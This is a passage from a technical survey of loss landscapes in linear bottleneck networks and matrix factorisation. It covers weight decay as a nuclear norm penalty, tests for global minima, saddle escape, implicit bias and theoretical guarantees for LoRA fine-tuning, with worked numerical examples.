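The second inequality holds because Q has no singular value above 1 and so cannot lengthen a vector. No factorisation can therefore have a penalty below ‖P‖_*. A factorisation reaches this bound when each singular piece has its own hidden unit, with outgoing weights √σᵢpᵢ and incoming weights √σᵢqᵢ. For example, in a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, weights of 2 and 2 give the product 4 with a penalty of 4, while weights of 1 and 4 give the same product with a penalty of 8.5.

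The nuclear norm is convex, because it is the maximum of the linear functions ⟨Q, P⟩ over all Q with singular values of at most 1. Minimising the penalised loss over the weights is thus the same as minimising

ℓ(P) + λ‖P‖_*

over matrices of rank at most k. If k is at least min(m, n), the rank limit excludes nothing and the problem is convex in P.

With plain squared error, the solution of the convex problem subtracts λ/2 from each singular value of A and sets to zero any that would become negative. For diag(3, 2, 1) and λ = 2, this gives diag(2, 1, 0), so the penalty lowers the rank from three to two without any cap on k.

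### A test for a global minimum

The loss is still not convex in the weights, so training could in principle stop somewhere worse than the convex solution. Let G again be the gradient of ℓ with respect to the product. At a critical point of the penalised loss,

GV = −λU and GᵀU = −λV.

Multiplying the first equation on the left by Uᵀ gives UᵀGV = −λUᵀU. Multiplying the second by Vᵀ and transposing gives UᵀGV = −λVᵀV. Since λ is not zero,

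UᵀU = VᵀV.

The factors are therefore balanced at every critical point. Stretching one factor and shrinking the other now changes the loss, and only rotations and reflections of the hidden units leave it unchanged. With ten hidden units, this reduces the dimension of the symmetry group from 100 to 45. Balance also implies that ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) equals ‖P‖_*, so ⟨G, P⟩ = −λ‖P‖_*.

Now suppose that the largest singular value of G is at most λ. For any other matrix M, of any rank, ⟨G, M⟩ is then at least −λ‖M‖_*. Since ℓ is convex,

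ℓ(M) ≥ ℓ(P) + ⟨G, M − P⟩ ≥ ℓ(P) − λ‖M‖_* + λ‖P‖_*.

Moving λ‖M‖_* to the left shows that no matrix has a lower penalised loss than P. *Reexamining Low Rank Matrix Factorization for Trace Norm Regularization* (2017) proposes checking this after training, which requires computing only the largest singular value of one matrix.

If a point fails the test, it does not solve the convex problem, but it may still be the global minimum for k hidden units. For diag(3, 2, 1) with λ = 2 and one hidden unit, the global minimum is diag(2, 0, 0). At this point, G = diag(−2, −4, −2), whose largest singular value is 4. Adding a second unit would reduce the loss.

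Every second-order point with an idle unit passes. If P has rank below k, we can again rotate the hidden units so that one of them has no incoming or no outgoing weights. Because UᵀU = VᵀV, that unit then has neither. Giving it incoming and outgoing weights of length ε, as before, lowers ℓ by about σε², where σ is the largest singular value of G, but adds λε² to the penalty. If σ is above λ, the total falls and the point is a strict saddle.

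When k is larger than min(m, n), there is always an idle unit, so every second-order point is a global minimum. McRae and Zhang note that k = min(m, n) is already enough. The only case left to check is a product of rank k. If V is the square factor, it is invertible, and G = −λUV⁻¹. Since UᵀU = VᵀV, it follows that GᵀG = λ²I, so every singular value of G is exactly λ and the point is a global minimum. If U is the square factor, the same argument works for Gᵀ.

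This confirms the second half of the 2014 claim for smooth convex losses. But Laurent and von Brecht's theorem gives the same guarantee for local minima with the same number of units and no penalty on the weights. The claim's comparison both added units and penalised the weights, but only the extra units were necessary.

The penalty does have other benefits. It guarantees that a minimum exists, even for Gillis and Glineur's matrix with a missing entry, where the loss has no minimum without the penalty. It also limits overfitting. McRae and Zhang's error bound for noisy data stops growing with k once λ is large enough to match the noise.

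### What the cited source proves

The 2006 article that Neyshabur and colleagues cite for their guarantee is mainly about computation. In the preprint, *Computational Enhancements in Low-Rank Semidefinite Programming*, Burer and Choi (2004) speed up an existing algorithm for semidefinite programs. They choose the step length more exactly, reduce the number of columns during training and try second-order methods. They do not study a general convex loss with weight decay, and they cite earlier work by Burer and Monteiro for the proof that the algorithm converges.

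Minimising the nuclear norm can be written as a semidefinite program, which connects it to weight decay. If we stack U on top of V to form a matrix R with m + n rows and define X = RRᵀ, then X contains UVᵀ as a block, and the sum of its diagonal entries is the weight penalty, ‖U‖² + ‖V‖². Finding the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that matches N observed entries therefore means minimising this penalty, which is a linear function of X, under N linear constraints.

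Burer and Monteiro (2005), in *Local Minima and Convergence in Low-Rank Semidefinite Programming*, prove that their algorithm reaches a global minimum of such a program if

k(k + 1)/2 > N + 1.

This is almost the same condition as in the later theorem of Boumal, Voroninski and Bandeira. Burer and Monteiro's algorithm turns the constraints into penalty terms and solves a sequence of unconstrained problems. The theorem assumes that the algorithm finds a local minimum of each problem, that the factors stay bounded and that the constraints hold in the limit.

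It also requires an extra term, μ det(RᵀR), where μ is positive and shrinks to zero as the algorithm proceeds. This term forces a column of R to become redundant. If R had full rank k, the inequality would guarantee a way to change RRᵀ without changing the cost or any constraint. Some such change would always lower the determinant, so the point would not be a local minimum. R must therefore have rank below k at a local minimum, and the redundant column gives global optimality in the limit.

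Burer and Monteiro leave the determinant out of their experiments because they know of no fast, numerically stable way to compute its gradient. They also report that the algorithm converges in practice without it.

Burer and Choi also check their results afterwards. With the new step length, their main method satisfied the constraints to the target accuracy within five hours on 10 of 14 large problems. They then computed the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues at an optimum. For the nuclear norm problem, this condition is a version of the test on the largest singular value.

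The cited work therefore supports the claim for linear costs and constraints, under conditions that the 2014 sentence leaves out. Burer and Monteiro's theorem does not directly cover a squared-error loss, which is not linear in X, but the argument with the idle unit does.

### Why a small k still matters

With few hidden units, training minimises ℓ(P) + λ‖P‖_* over matrices of rank at most k, which still do not form a convex set. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) cites a proof that, for plain squared error with two factors and weight decay, every critical point is nevertheless a global minimum or a strict saddle. For other losses, McRae and Zhang construct problems with bad local minima for every λ, including zero.

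One might hope that the penalty would make the rank limit irrelevant. As λ grows, the rank of the convex solution tends to fall, and once it is below k, the network can represent the solution with a unit to spare. A small change to the 3×3 example from the previous section shows why this is not enough. Let A = diag(1, 0.1, 0.1), write E = P − A, and let the loss be

Σ Eᵢⱼ² − 0.4(E₁₁ − (E₂₂ + E₃₃)/√2)².

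The network has two hidden units.

| λ | Convex solution | Its rank | Other critical point | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | diag(1, 0.1, 0.1) | 3 | diag(0, 0.57, 0.57) | bad local minimum |
| 0.1 | diag(0.99, 0.02, 0.02) | 3 | diag(0, 0.49, 0.49) | bad local minimum |
| 0.2 | diag(0.93, 0, 0) | 1 | diag(0, 0.40, 0.40) | bad local minimum |
| 0.3 | diag(0.84, 0, 0) | 1 | diag(0, 0.32, 0.32) | strict saddle |

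The rank of the convex solution drops to one when λ reaches about 0.13, but the bad minimum remains until λ reaches about 0.30. At λ = 0.2, the penalised loss is 0.53 at the bad minimum and 0.21 at the convex solution.

The convex solution needs only one of the two units, but the bad minimum uses both. Increasing the first diagonal entry by ε² would, on its own, reduce the loss by 0.86ε². But one of the units would have to take on new weights, which add 0.81ε² to the error elsewhere and 0.20ε² to the penalty, so the loss rises overall. A third unit could take on these weights without adding the 0.81ε², and the point would become a saddle. The outcome depends on whether the network has an idle unit at the point where training stops, and the rank of the convex solution does not determine that.

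A large enough λ removes every bad minimum for any smooth convex loss and any k, but only by making the network useless. If P is a nonzero critical product and G₀ is the gradient of ℓ at the zero matrix, convexity gives

−λ‖P‖_* = ⟨G, P⟩ ≥ ⟨G₀, P⟩ ≥ −σ₀‖P‖_*,

where σ₀ is the largest singular value of G₀. This is impossible if λ is above σ₀, so the only critical point left is the one with all weights zero. In the 3×3 example this happens above λ = 1.31.

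### More than one hidden layer

In deeper linear networks, weight decay can create bad minima that were not there before. Chen and colleagues show this for plain squared error with three or more weight matrices. The smallest case has one input, one output and two hidden layers of one unit each:

(1 − uvw)² + (λ/2)(u² + v² + w²).

Without the penalty, the origin is a non-strict saddle. Adding the penalty makes the Hessian there λ times the identity matrix, so the origin becomes a local minimum for every positive λ. At λ = 0.1, the loss is 1 at the origin and 0.15 at u = v = w = 1. With only two weights, the origin remains a saddle when λ is below 2 and becomes the global minimum when λ is above 2.

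The difference comes from the penalty that each depth puts on the product. In *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) describe weight decay on L factors as a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. For two factors this is the nuclear norm. For three, the power is 2/3 and the penalty is no longer convex. In the example, a small positive product ρ reduces the squared error by about 2ρ but adds at least 1.5λρ^(2/3) to the penalty, which is more than the reduction when ρ is close to zero. Kamber and Parhi also give a formula for the λ at which zero becomes the best solution. In this example it is about 0.79, so the origin is a bad minimum for every positive λ below that.

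Larger matrices can have several bad minima of this kind. By Chen and colleagues' classification, factorising diag(3, 2, 1) into three weight matrices, with hidden layers at least three units wide and a small penalty, gives four products that are local minima. These products keep zero, one, two or all three of the singular components, largest first and slightly shrunk. Only the product that keeps all three is a global minimum. The hidden layers do not limit the rank here, so a guarantee for weight decay with enough hidden units does not extend to deeper linear networks.

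### An implicit preference for small weights

Neyshabur and colleagues ran their main experiments without a penalty, and suggested that training itself might favour solutions with small weights. Adding weight decay slightly reduced the error on new images, and the error still fell as the networks grew.

A penalty such as weight decay changes the loss, so it can create or remove local minima. An implicit preference for small weights leaves the loss unchanged and affects only which minimum training reaches.

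Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues made the idea precise in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017). They studied the model UUᵀ with U square, so that k = n and the hidden layer does not limit the rank. When there are few measurements, many matrices fit the data exactly. They conjectured that gradient descent with tiny steps, starting very close to zero, converges to the one with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved a version of this for measurements whose coefficient matrices commute, meaning that they can be multiplied in any order with the same result.

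The conjecture does not hold in general. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) argue in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* that training from a tiny start instead favours low rank, and they give a counterexample. A 4×4 completion problem of the same kind shows the difference:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | missing | missing | 1 | 2 |
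| Row 2 | missing | missing | 2 | missing |
| Row 3 | 1 | 2 | missing | missing |
| Row 4 | 2 | missing | missing | missing |

For a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, the nuclear norm is the sum of the diagonal entries. The smallest possible sum here is 8, reached by a rank-two matrix with 2 in every diagonal position. But when training starts from tiny weights, the matrix first grows along a single direction, in which all four entries have the same sign. This leads to xxᵀ with x = (1, 2, 1, 2), which fits every observed entry and has rank one and nuclear norm 10.

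Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a case in which the nuclear norm grows without limit. The factors U and V are separate 2×2 matrices, and the data are the matrix with rows (missing, 1) and (1, 0). If the missing entry is x, the nuclear norm is √(x² + 4), which has its minimum of 2 at x = 0. But when the factors start balanced and training takes infinitely small steps, the determinant of the product UV cannot change sign. If it starts positive, x times the lower-right entry must stay larger than the product of the other two entries. As training fits the data, those two entries approach 1 and the lower-right entry approaches 0, so x must grow to infinity. UV therefore approaches a matrix of rank one while its nuclear norm keeps growing.

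## What gradient training does in a linear bottleneck

Under plain squared error, gradient descent reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point, though it may spend most of its time near saddles on the way. When bad local minima exist, no general theorem predicts which minimum training reaches. Gradient methods have usually found a good one, both on the weighted problems of 2003 and in the low-rank fine-tuning of language models today, but few researchers have measured how often they fail.

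### Why gradient descent does not stop at a strict saddle

Near a critical point, a step of size η multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature c by about 1 − ηc. If c is negative, this factor is above one, so even a tiny displacement grows until training leaves the saddle. Only a very thin set of starting points leads into the saddle, such as the line u = −v for the loss (1 − uv)². Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues used this idea in 2016 to prove that if gradient descent from a random start converges, it converges to a second-order point with probability one. Ge, Huang and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2015 for stochastic gradient descent with added noise. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (Kim, Kim and Ryu, 2025) restates the 2016 theorem.

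The 2016 theorem requires steps that are small compared with the curvature. In a factorised loss the curvature grows with the weights, so no single step size works for every starting point. For (1 − uv)² with u = v = 10, a step of size 0.1 moves both weights to −188, and the next step moves them much further from the minimum. In *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent*, Mu and Klabjan (2025) identify this unbounded curvature as the reason standard convergence proofs do not cover low-rank fine-tuning.

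One remedy is a line search, which shortens each step until the loss falls enough. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) extends the guarantee to this method for almost every start and almost every initial step size. A few step sizes can still fail badly. For one function in the paper, an initial step size of 1 leads straight to a strict saddle from every start at a distance of more than 2 from the origin.

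None of these results limits how long training stays near a saddle. If training starts a small distance δ from a saddle where the lowest curvature is −c, it takes a time of about log(1/δ)/c to leave, where time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Valavi, Liu and Ramadge (2020), in *The Landscape of Matrix Factorization Revisited*, calculate the lowest curvature at the saddles of plain squared error and show that it can be arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a network with one hidden unit can be at a saddle when it fits the 1 in diag(3, 1) instead of the 3. If the unit's outgoing and incoming weights both have length 1, the lowest curvature is −4. If the outgoing weights have length 10 and the incoming weights 0.1, the product is the same but the lowest curvature is only −0.16, so training takes about 25 times as long to leave.

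Training from small weights avoids such lopsided saddles. With infinitely small steps, UᵀU and VᵀV change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. If it starts at zero, training can reach only balanced saddles, where UᵀU = VᵀV. Valavi and colleagues prove that the downward curvature at these saddles has a minimum strength, which depends on the smallest nonzero singular value of A and the gaps between its distinct singular values. For diag(3, 2, 1), every balanced saddle has a direction with curvature −2 or lower.

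### Learning one component at a time

Suppose that a hidden unit has outgoing weights √s·p and incoming weights √s·q, where σpqᵀ is one of A's singular pieces. The unit then contributes a piece of size s to the product, and gradient descent with very small steps changes this size at the rate

ds/dt = 4s(σ − s).

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved this equation in their 2013 paper, up to a constant that depends on how one scales the loss. The size s follows an S-shaped curve. It grows exponentially while it is small, at a rate proportional to σ, and levels off as it approaches σ. Starting from s₀, it reaches half of σ at time

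t = log(σ/s₀ − 1) / (4σ).

For example, let A be diag(3, 2, 1) and give each of three hidden units weights of length 0.001, so that s₀ is one millionth. With a step size of 0.001, the three pieces take about this many steps:

| Singular value | Steps to reach half size | Steps from 10% to 90% of full size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,240 | 370 |
| 2 | 1,810 | 550 |
| 1 | 3,450 | 1,100 |

The error stays close to 14 for about a thousand steps, then falls to 5 and soon afterwards to 1. It stays near 1 for several hundred steps before falling to zero. With only two hidden units, training stops at the global minimum, diag(3, 2, 0), where the error is 1.

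In practice the hidden units start in random directions. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that if the starting weights are small enough, the directions settle before the product grows noticeably. The singular pieces then appear in order of size, largest first. If ρ is the scale of the starting weights, training stays near each saddle for a time proportional to log(1/ρ), then moves to the next one in a time that does not depend on ρ. After a time of s·log(1/ρ), the product contains almost exactly the pieces larger than 1/(2s), if the network has enough hidden units for them.

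A network with k hidden units, trained from tiny weights, therefore passes close to the saddles that keep the largest 0, 1, …, k − 1 pieces, in that order, and then reaches the global minimum. For Srebro and Jaakkola's noisy 1000×30 matrices with three hidden units, 4,525 of the critical products are saddles. Training passes close to three of them and never comes near most of the others.

A plateau is easy to mistake for a bad local minimum, because the gradient is almost zero and the loss may hardly change for thousands of steps. Plateaus can be longest when two singular values are nearly equal. Suppose one hidden unit is trained to fit diag(3, 2.99) and starts with ten times as much weight on the 2.99 component as on the 3 component. The product reaches nearly full size within about 1,500 steps of size 0.001, but reversing the proportions takes about 230,000 steps. Stopping during the plateau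 would make little difference, because the error falls only from about 9 to 8.94.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that in a six-layer linear network, ordinary gradient descent learned five singular values in descending order. Stochastic gradient descent went through the same stages but took longer over each one.

Depth lengthens the first plateau much more. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Jacot and colleagues that the time to leave the origin grows like the logarithm of 1/ρ with two weight matrices, but like a power of 1/ρ with more than two. When the target is 1 and every weight starts at 0.001, learning takes about 3.5 units of time for the loss (1 − uv)² and about 500 for (1 − uvw)². The theory is less complete for nonlinear networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron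 Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs for two-layer networks on particular training data and describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

### Which minimum training reaches

When a loss has bad local minima, gradient training can avoid saddles and still end in one of those minima. In the extreme case, Yalcin and colleagues' missing-entry problems, training fails from almost every start. Starting from small weights can make the outcome less random, because the strongest direction at the origin grows fastest, but this only helps if that direction is clearly stronger than the rest.

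In Srebro and Jaakkola's 2×2 example, with double weight on the diagonal entries, starting from small weights only slightly favours the global minimum. The gradient at the origin is −2 times the matrix with rows (2, 1.1) and (1, −2), whose singular values are 2.31 and 2.21. The stronger direction leads towards the global minimum and the weaker one towards the bad minimum. If the network's weights start at about 0.001, the component along the stronger direction grows only about 1.35 times as much as the other before the weights reach full size. A factor of ten would require starting weights of about 10⁻²³. At any practical starting size, the random start largely determines which minimum training reaches.

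Srebro and Jaakkola nevertheless had good results with gradient methods. For each V they calculated the best U directly, so they only had to search over V. They searched with conjugate gradient descent, which combines the current gradient with earlier search directions, and chose the length of each step by a line search over long distances. They found this "very effective in avoiding local minima". The long steps may explain part of its success, since they can cross barriers that would stop smaller steps.

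Their other method was a form of expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between filling in missing values and refitting the model. For entry weights W scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each round replaces the current approximation X by the best unweighted rank-k approximation of

W∘A + (1 − W)∘X.

A missing entry takes its value from X, an entry with weight 1 takes it from the data, and any other entry takes a mixture of the two. The method has no step size and no randomness, so the result depends entirely on the first X. Starting from X = A works reasonably well unless some entry weights are close to zero. Meaningless data values in those entries can then disrupt the search. Starting from X = 0 avoids that problem, but when few entries carry weight, the method often settles at a local minimum whose predictions are too small.

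EM also often converged to a bad minimum, with errors far higher than expected, when the noise was much stronger than the signal. Conjugate gradients were much better at finding the global minimum in these cases, though Srebro and Jaakkola do not say how many runs of either method failed. The experiments used 1000×30 matrices of rank three, in which each entry had its own noise level and was weighted by the inverse of its noise variance. When these variances differed by up to a factor of 100, the weighted fit generally had less than one twentieth of the reconstruction error of an unweighted fit.

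Postponing the rank limit improved EM. The search starts from X = 0 at full rank and lowers the permitted rank by one in each round until it reaches k. With 30 columns and k = 3, this takes 27 rounds. Without a rank limit, an entry with weight w would cover a fraction 1 − (1 − w)ᵗ of the distance to its target in t rounds. After 27 rounds this is 94% for w = 0.1 but only 24% for w = 0.01. The reliable, high-weight entries are therefore mostly in place by the time the rank limit becomes tight. The procedure resembles training with spare hidden units and removing them later. It worked very well in the experiments, but success isn't guaranteed, because new bad minima can appear whenever the rank falls.

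### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, has become the standard method for fine-tuning a large pretrained model with limited compute. It replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + UVᵀ, freezes W₀, and trains only U and V. For a 1,000×1,000 matrix and rank k = 8, this means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. One factor starts at random and the other at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model. Common values of k are 4, 8 and 16.

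The correction is a linear bottleneck, but the layers around it are nonlinear. Cross-entropy is convex in the model's final outputs but generally not in a correction to an inner layer, so the results for convex losses do not apply directly.

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, restore convexity by assuming that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the outputs depend on the correction almost linearly. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, the theory behind this approximation.) Let N be the number of training examples and K the number of outputs for each example, with K = 1 for a yes-or-no task. If

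k(k + 1)/2 > KN,

then a slightly perturbed version of the loss has no bad local minima. The reason is the same count of dimensions as for semidefinite programs, because the loss depends on the correction only through KN numbers. Jang and colleagues also prove that unrestricted fine-tuning has a solution whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN, so a network that meets their condition can always represent a best solution.

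This guarantee suits small data sets. With k = 16, the left-hand side is 136, so the guarantee covers at most 135 examples of a yes-or-no task or 45 examples with three outputs each. For 10,000 examples with three outputs, k would have to be at least 245. Jang and colleagues cite earlier experiments that support the approximation for many language tasks, but not all.

Kim and colleagues do not use the linear approximation. They assume that unrestricted fine-tuning with a nuclear norm penalty, the equivalent of weight decay on the factors, has a global minimum X* of rank r*, and that k is at least r*. They also assume that the loss without the penalty curves upwards enough, but not too sharply, near X*. For corrections X of rank at most k within some distance of X*, the slope along the line between X and X* must change by at least α times the distance between them, and the curvature in certain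 low-rank directions must be at most β.

If β is below 2α, every second-order point in this region is a global minimum. Otherwise a second-order point X may be bad, but then it must have rank k. Its singular values σᵢ must also satisfy

σ_k ≥ (2α/β)σ_r*,

and the squared distance from X to X* must be at least

(σ²_{r*+1} + … + σ²_k) / (1 − 2ασ_r*/(βσ_k)).

Kim and colleagues conclude that LoRA training either finds a low-rank global minimum or fails by reaching a solution of rank k with large weights, which would be easy to recognise.

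The idle-unit argument already shows that a bad minimum has rank k when the loss is convex. The new result does not need convexity everywhere, and it adds that the least-used hidden unit must make a sizeable contribution. But if k = r*, the sum in the last formula is empty and the limit on σ_k holds automatically, so the result shows only that the rank is k. Even with a spare unit, a bad solution need not be large. In McRae and Zhang's 3×3 example with r* = 1 and two hidden units, the bad minimum diag(0, √2/3, √2/3) has norm 0.67, while the true matrix has norm 1. The theorem guarantees that the bad solution is large only if its smaller singular values are large compared with X*.

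Kim and colleagues checked their assumptions on two models, a language model that classified the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and an image model trained on CIFAR-100. Without a penalty, the highest rank of any correction was 749 in the language model and 752 in the image model. With λ = 0.001, these ranks were 107 and 12, and the language model needed λ = 0.005 to reach rank 5. The assumption that k is at least r* is therefore realistic for the usual k only if weight decay is strong enough.

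They also estimated α and β from 1,000 random samples for each k:

| Hidden units k | α | β | β/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0061 | 0.0492 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 0.0029 | 0.0539 | 18.7 |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 0.0726 | 321 |
| 64 | −0.0445 | 0.3371 | not defined |

The ratio β/α was at least 2 in all of these cases, so the theorem did not rule out bad minima, and at k = 64 its assumptions failed. Random samples can easily miss the most extreme directions, so the true ratios may be higher.

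In a further experiment on the film reviews, with k = 8 and λ = 0.01, the usual start at zero led to a solution with low rank and small weights. A large random start led to one with high rank, large weights and poor accuracy on new data. Smaller random starts did not produce such failures. The experiment supports the usual choice of starting point and gives an example of failure, but it does not measure how often failures occur.

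Kim and colleagues also argue that weight decay steers training towards low rank, but their bound gives little support for this at practical settings. Even for training on one example at a time, with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, it guarantees only that a matrix of rank about 6,000 or less approximates the final correction to within 1%. This adds nothing when there are eight hidden units, because the correction's rank then cannot exceed eight.

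### More hidden units in LoRA

A more recent theorem gives the number of hidden units that would remove the bad minima. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, prove that every second-order point is a global minimum if, in terms of α and β,

k > (β/α − 1)² r*.

Here α and β must bound the curvature in every direction of rank up to k + r*. The theorem covers cross-entropy in a nonlinear model, but it requires four times as many units as the earlier theorem for well-conditioned losses.

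The measurements by Kim and colleagues suggest that the condition is hard to meet. Their ratio would require more than 49 hidden units for each unit of true rank at k = 8, and more than 313 at k = 16. Adding hidden units would raise the requirement faster than it raises k. The comparison is approximate because the two papers define the curvature limits differently, but the stricter definition in the newer theorem should make the ratio larger.

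In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, larger k gave better results. When they fine-tuned one matrix of a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another, raising k from 4 to 256 lowered the cross-entropy on held-out data from 0.850 to 0.775. For an image model, the improvement was only from 1.230 to 1.224. Neither result shows that the smaller networks were stuck at bad minima, since a larger k also allows a better global minimum.

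The same difficulty affects an experiment in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The experiment adapted a small part of two layers in a language model with 1.5 billion weights and compared the training loss for different k on three tasks. Below a certain k, training ended at a visibly higher loss. Above it, the curves nearly coincided and approached the loss of unrestricted fine-tuning. One would expect the same pattern if the smaller networks simply could not represent the best correction.

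Nguyen-Chi and colleagues also prove that no k is large enough for every nonconvex loss. A simple example shows why. Let p = u₁v₁ + … + u_kv_k and consider

(p² − 1)² + (λ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²).

When all the weights are zero, the loss is 1. Small weights of size ε increase the penalty in proportion to ε² but reduce the first term only in proportion to ε⁴, so the origin is a local minimum for every positive λ and every k. Setting u₁ = v₁ = 1 and the other weights to zero gives a loss of λ, which is lower if λ is below 1. Extra hidden units do not remove the minimum at the origin, because the slope of (p² − 1)² with respect to p is zero there. If this function were convex, a zero slope would mean that p = 0 was already the best value.

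Guarantees on how fast training converges are weaker than those on where it stops. Mu and Klabjan prove that the smallest gradient norm in T steps of LoRA training falls at least as fast as a constant divided by log T. This bound is only half as large after a million steps as after a thousand. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proves guarantees that need only polynomially many steps, for both exact and stochastic gradients. A small gradient does not show whether training has reached a global minimum, a plateau or a bad minimum.

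### Which models are safe

For common models with a linear bottleneck, the loss and the data decide whether bad minima are possible:

| Model | Training loss | Bad local minima |
|---|---|---|
| Linear autoencoder | squared error on every input | none |
| Linear regression with every output recorded | plain squared error | none |
| Linear regression with missing labels | squared error on the recorded labels | possible |
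| Weighted word embeddings | squared error with unequal entry weights | possible |
| Linear classifier with fewer hidden units than classes | cross-entropy | possible |
| LoRA in a nonlinear model | usually cross-entropy | possible |

Baldi and Hornik's theorem covers linear autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their inputs through a narrow hidden layer. Regression also has no bad local minima when the matrix of entry weights has rank one.

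This pattern does not hold when labels are missing. In drug research, for example, laboratories may test each molecule for only some of the properties that a model should predict. The problem is then a form of matrix completion, and theorems that assume entries are missing at random may not apply, because researchers choose which tests to run.

Word embeddings represent each word by a short list of numbers, which can be found by factorising a table of how often words occur together. Li, Liang and Risteski (2016), in *Recovery guarantee of weighted low-rank approximation via alternating minimization*, note that counts for rare pairs are noisier and that a simple weighting can give much better embeddings. They prove that a training method can recover the true matrix even from a random start, up to an error that depends on the noise. The method alternates between finding the best U for the current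 V and the best V for the current U, and it sets unusually long rows to zero.

Their theorem requires that no row or column of the true matrix dominates, that the entry weights cover all the directions that matter in each row, and that the table of entry weights is close to a table of ones. For n×n matrices, the largest singular value of the difference between these two tables may be at most a small fraction of n. In the version that starts from a singular value decomposition, this fraction shrinks at least as fast as 1/k². Embeddings often have hundreds of factors, so their entry weights would have to be very even to meet this condition, and weights that depend strongly on word frequency may not be. The theorem also covers only the path of one algorithm, so the loss could still have bad minima elsewhere.

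A linear classifier with at least as many hidden units as classes is filling, so it has no bad local minima. But a linear model with 300 hidden units that predicts the next word from a vocabulary of 50,000 is a bottleneck trained with cross-entropy, and no general theorem rules out bad minima there. This does not mean that such a model usually has them or that training often finds them.

### How often training gets stuck

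The clearest recent measurements come from Shen and colleagues, who ran gradient descent on deliberately difficult missing-entry problems based on the construction by Yalcin and colleagues, with matrices from 40×40 to 80×80. For each size, they made 50 runs at each of two distances from ambiguous data, meaning data that several matrices fit exactly. They counted a run as successful if the distance to the true matrix fell below 0.02. Runs generally succeeded less often as the matrices grew and as the data came closer to being ambiguous. Their method for escaping local minima raised the success rate, but it too failed more often on the harder problems.

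They also trained a small quadratic network, in which each hidden unit squares its input, to distinguish two species of iris. Gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent both stalled at a positive loss, while Adam, which adapts its step sizes, kept slowly reducing the loss. A network whose loss has stalled could therefore be on a plateau rather than at a bad local minimum, and only checking the curvature or training for much longer could distinguish the two.

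The LoRA experiments compare losses for different k or show individual failures, but none gives the share of ordinary runs that end at a bad minimum. Comparable counts also seem to be missing for regression with missing labels, weighted word embeddings and narrow linear classifiers. Measuring this share would require many runs with the same data and k, and a reliable estimate of the lowest loss that k hidden units can achieve.
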